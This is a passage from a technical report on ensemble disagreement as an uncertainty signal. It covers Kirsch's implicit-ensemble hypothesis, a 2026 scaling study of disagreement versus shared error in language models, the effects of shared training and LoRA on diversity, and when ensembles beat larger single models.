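Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers one explanation for why disagreement might shrink in larger models. Suppose four ensemble members give an option probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. Their disagreement is 0.102 nats. If they are grouped into two pairs, each with one member at 0.9 and one at 0.5, both pairs average 0.7 and the disagreement between the pairs is zero, even though there is no new information about the input.

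As the groups get larger, their averages become more alike. Kirsch showed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, treating them first as 24 separate members and finally as two groups of 12. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers fell sharply, and the AUROC for detecting these photographs slowly declined.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally, by averaging over many units that would give different answers on their own. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the layers reduced the disagreement among ten copies and left accuracy about the same. But the AUROC for telling pictures of clothing from digits rose slightly, so the smaller disagreement scores were no worse at ranking the inputs. A team that moves to a larger model may therefore only need to reset its threshold.

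If the explanation is right, we should be able to recover some of the hidden disagreement. Many image classifiers average their features over a grid of positions, such as 7 by 7, before applying the last layer. Kirsch removed the averaging and applied the last layer to each position, which gives 49 predictions from one pass through the network. The disagreement among these predictions is the new uncertainty score. In a ResNet the last layer is linear, so averaging the 49 sets of logits gives the original logits, and the model's answer can stay the same.

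For the ResNets, the new score was better overall than the entropy of the ordinary prediction at finding inputs with low accuracy and high loss. After temperature scaling, it kept this advantage only among the inputs with the least uncertainty. Positions may also disagree simply because an object fills only part of the picture. The experiments included no language models, and Kirsch acknowledges that they don't prove the explanation.

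### Disagreement and shared error in language models

Shrinking disagreement would be no problem if everything else the models don't know shrank at the same rate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this for language models in November 2026, using the split of the loss described at the start of this report:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

Here E is the irreducible loss, so the left side is the average member's epistemic loss. The first bracket is the part visible as disagreement between members, and the second is the shared error that remains after pooling.

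The team pools predictions by averaging the members' log-probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. Suppose one member gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each 0.5. The pooled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first token comes next, the members' average loss is 0.399 nats and the pooled loss is 0.288. If the second comes next, the losses are 1.498 and 1.386. Pooling lowers the loss by 0.112 nats in both cases, so this reduction can be used to measure the members' disagreement without knowing the right answer. With an ordinary average of probabilities, the reduction would depend on which token came next.

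The study made 72 comparisons among groups of public models on web text collected in August 2026, and added a family of small models that the team trained. The cleanest comparisons used copies that differed only in their random seeds. The largest such copies came from Delphi, a family of open models with three copies at each size. The table gives Delphi's losses in nats per byte of text, with an assumed E of 0.334. Three copies show only about two thirds of the disagreement that a very large ensemble would, so the team multiplied their disagreement by 1.5.

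| Parameters per model | Disagreement | Shared error | Disagreement as a share of epistemic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.031 | 0.300 | 9.3% |
| 1.9 billion | 0.022 | 0.176 | 10.9% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 0.096 | 14.4% |

Disagreement and shared error both shrink as models grow, but shared error shrinks faster. Across the families, disagreement was proportional to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in model size therefore reduced disagreement by 17% to 37%, while shared error fell by 32% to 53%.

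The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, which explains part of the fall in disagreement in the table. In the team's own models, though, disagreement changed little with training after an early phase. It persisted most on tokens that are hard to predict, which may be why it falls so slowly overall.

Even at 9.7 billion parameters, disagreement accounts for only about a seventh of the epistemic loss.

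### Which predictions are uncertain

Disagreement can account for a small part of the total and still show where a model is weak. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the true probabilities and measured how far each family's predictions were from the stronger model's in individual contexts. They then tried to predict this distance from the ensemble's disagreement, from the entropy of one member's prediction, and from a linear probe on one member's activations. The table gives R² for the largest models in each family. An R² of 1 means the distance was predicted perfectly, and 0 means the predictions were no better than always guessing the average distance.

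| Family | Disagreement | Entropy of one model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Disagreement was the best predictor in all four families. Entropy did badly because it is also high when the next token is truly unpredictable. But in the team's own much smaller models, entropy did better than disagreement at every size. The probe had only 1,152 training contexts, so its poor result is weak evidence of what a well-trained probe could do.

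### The unknown minimum

Nobody knows the irreducible loss of web text, and the conclusion about shares depends on it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss that any model they tested had reached. The effect on the Delphi results is large:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Share visible at 447 million parameters | Share visible at 9.7 billion |
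|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The true value can't be zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word of the web. For all the public families, the trend reverses only if the value is below about 0.20, which is well outside the plausible range. We can therefore be fairly confident that disagreement covers a growing share, but the size of that share is uncertain. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives a share between 11% and 25% for Delphi.

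The measured fall in disagreement doesn't depend on this assumption, and neither does the next result.

### Diversity lost through shared training

One way to reduce the training compute of a deep ensemble is to train a single model part of the way, then continue with several copies that see the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared such pairs with pairs that were separate from the beginning. If the members share the first b units of a training run of length T, and the pair keeps a fraction R of the disagreement of a separate pair, then the loss of diversity is approximately

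1 − R = 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

If two members share half of their training, b/T is 0.5, and 0.857 × 0.5^0.445 is about 0.63. The pair therefore loses about 63% of its disagreement, while the sharing saves only a quarter of the pair's total training compute. Even sharing an eighth of the run removes about 34% of the disagreement.

The team tested shared fractions from 0.5% to 62.5%. The formula can't hold at b/T = 1, where it gives a loss of 86% even though two copies with no separate training must be identical.

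Continuing training with pairs of LoRA adapters instead of pairs of full copies reduced diversity further. In models that had finished 62.5% of their training, it lowered disagreement by another factor of two to four, to about 9% to 18% of the level between separately trained models. Raising the adapters' rank made each member better but didn't reliably restore diversity. The pooled adapters also had a higher loss than a single model whose training had continued in full.

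This appears to conflict with the image experiments of Mühlematter and colleagues, in which LoRA ensembles were more diverse than fully tuned copies. The adapters in the image experiments learned a new classification task, while the adapters here continued general training on the same kind of text. The adapters and full copies also used different optimiser settings, so the factor of two to four may not be due to the adapters alone. The image study compared LoRA ensembles with fully tuned copies of one pretrained model, while the 9% to 18% figure is relative to models trained separately from the start. A LoRA ensemble can therefore be more diverse than other ensembles built on one pretrained model and still miss most of the disagreement that separately pretrained models would show.

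The same limit probably applies to Bayesian methods that sample weights around one trained solution, although the study didn't measure them.

Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing brought little or no net benefit in a test with models of 3 to 51 million parameters. The reward raised the disagreement between a pair of members by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the individual members worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain from the added disagreement.

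A team may do better by combining existing models, which needs no new training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size. At a billion parameters, the fitted disagreement of these pairs was 0.029 nats per byte, slightly more than the 0.021 to 0.027 for copies that differed only in their seeds. Each answer still requires running both models, and pooling is easy only when they divide text into the same tokens.

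### An ensemble or one larger model

A developer who has enough compute to train two models could instead train one that is twice as large. The pair is better only if pooling lowers the loss by more than the extra size would. In a typical case, pooling two of Pythia's copies with 405 million parameters lowers the loss by about 0.015 nats per byte, while doubling the size lowers it by about 0.033, according to the family's fitted scaling law.

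Most of the ensembles in the study had a higher loss than a single larger model with the same budget, which agrees with the Plex results. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, as expected if disagreement between ensemble members falls more slowly than the rest of the loss.

The result also depends on what counts as the same budget. One pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each clearly beat a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. The pair tied with a 598-million-parameter model that used the same training compute but more data. That model also takes less compute to run, since the pair has about 24% more parameters in total. None of these models had completed a training schedule designed for this comparison, so this is a single example rather than a general rule.

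Under the fitted laws, ensembles must eventually outperform single models, but the predicted size at which this happens is extremely uncertain. For Pythia, with the amount of data fixed, a pair would overtake a single model at between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters per member. For DataDecide, with training compute fixed, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the irreducible loss, so the true uncertainty is larger.

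On specialised material such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, disagreement could be several times higher than on ordinary web text, and many ensembles already beat the larger model. An ensemble may therefore be more worthwhile when a service's inputs are unlike most of the pretraining data.

### How far the evidence reaches

In the models tested by Plex and the 2026 study, a larger model usually improves predictions more than an ensemble of smaller ones, and ensemble members gain more from separate pretraining than from separate fine-tuning. The Plex results suggest that most kinds of reliability will keep improving as pretraining loss falls. The newer scaling laws, however, imply that ensembles will become more competitive as models grow, though mostly at sizes where nobody has trained the necessary copies.

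Neither study tested these methods on models close in size to today's largest. The largest Plex model had 880 million parameters. In the 2026 study, the largest copies that differed only in their seeds had 9.7 billion, and the law for shared training comes from models with at most 170 million. The fraction of disagreement that remained after late branching rose with size, from 25% at 2.7 million parameters to 38% at 170 million, so models much larger than these might lose less disagreement than the formula predicts.

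The study included one pair of models with 671 billion parameters each, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1. But the two share their early training, so comparing them can't show how much separately trained models of that size would disagree.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues and Plex also did not measure whether disagreement between large post-trained assistants identifies the errors in a long answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how well models predict the next token of existing text, and their main comparisons used base models, which they found to be well calibrated. Plex tested classifiers and models that produce very short answers.
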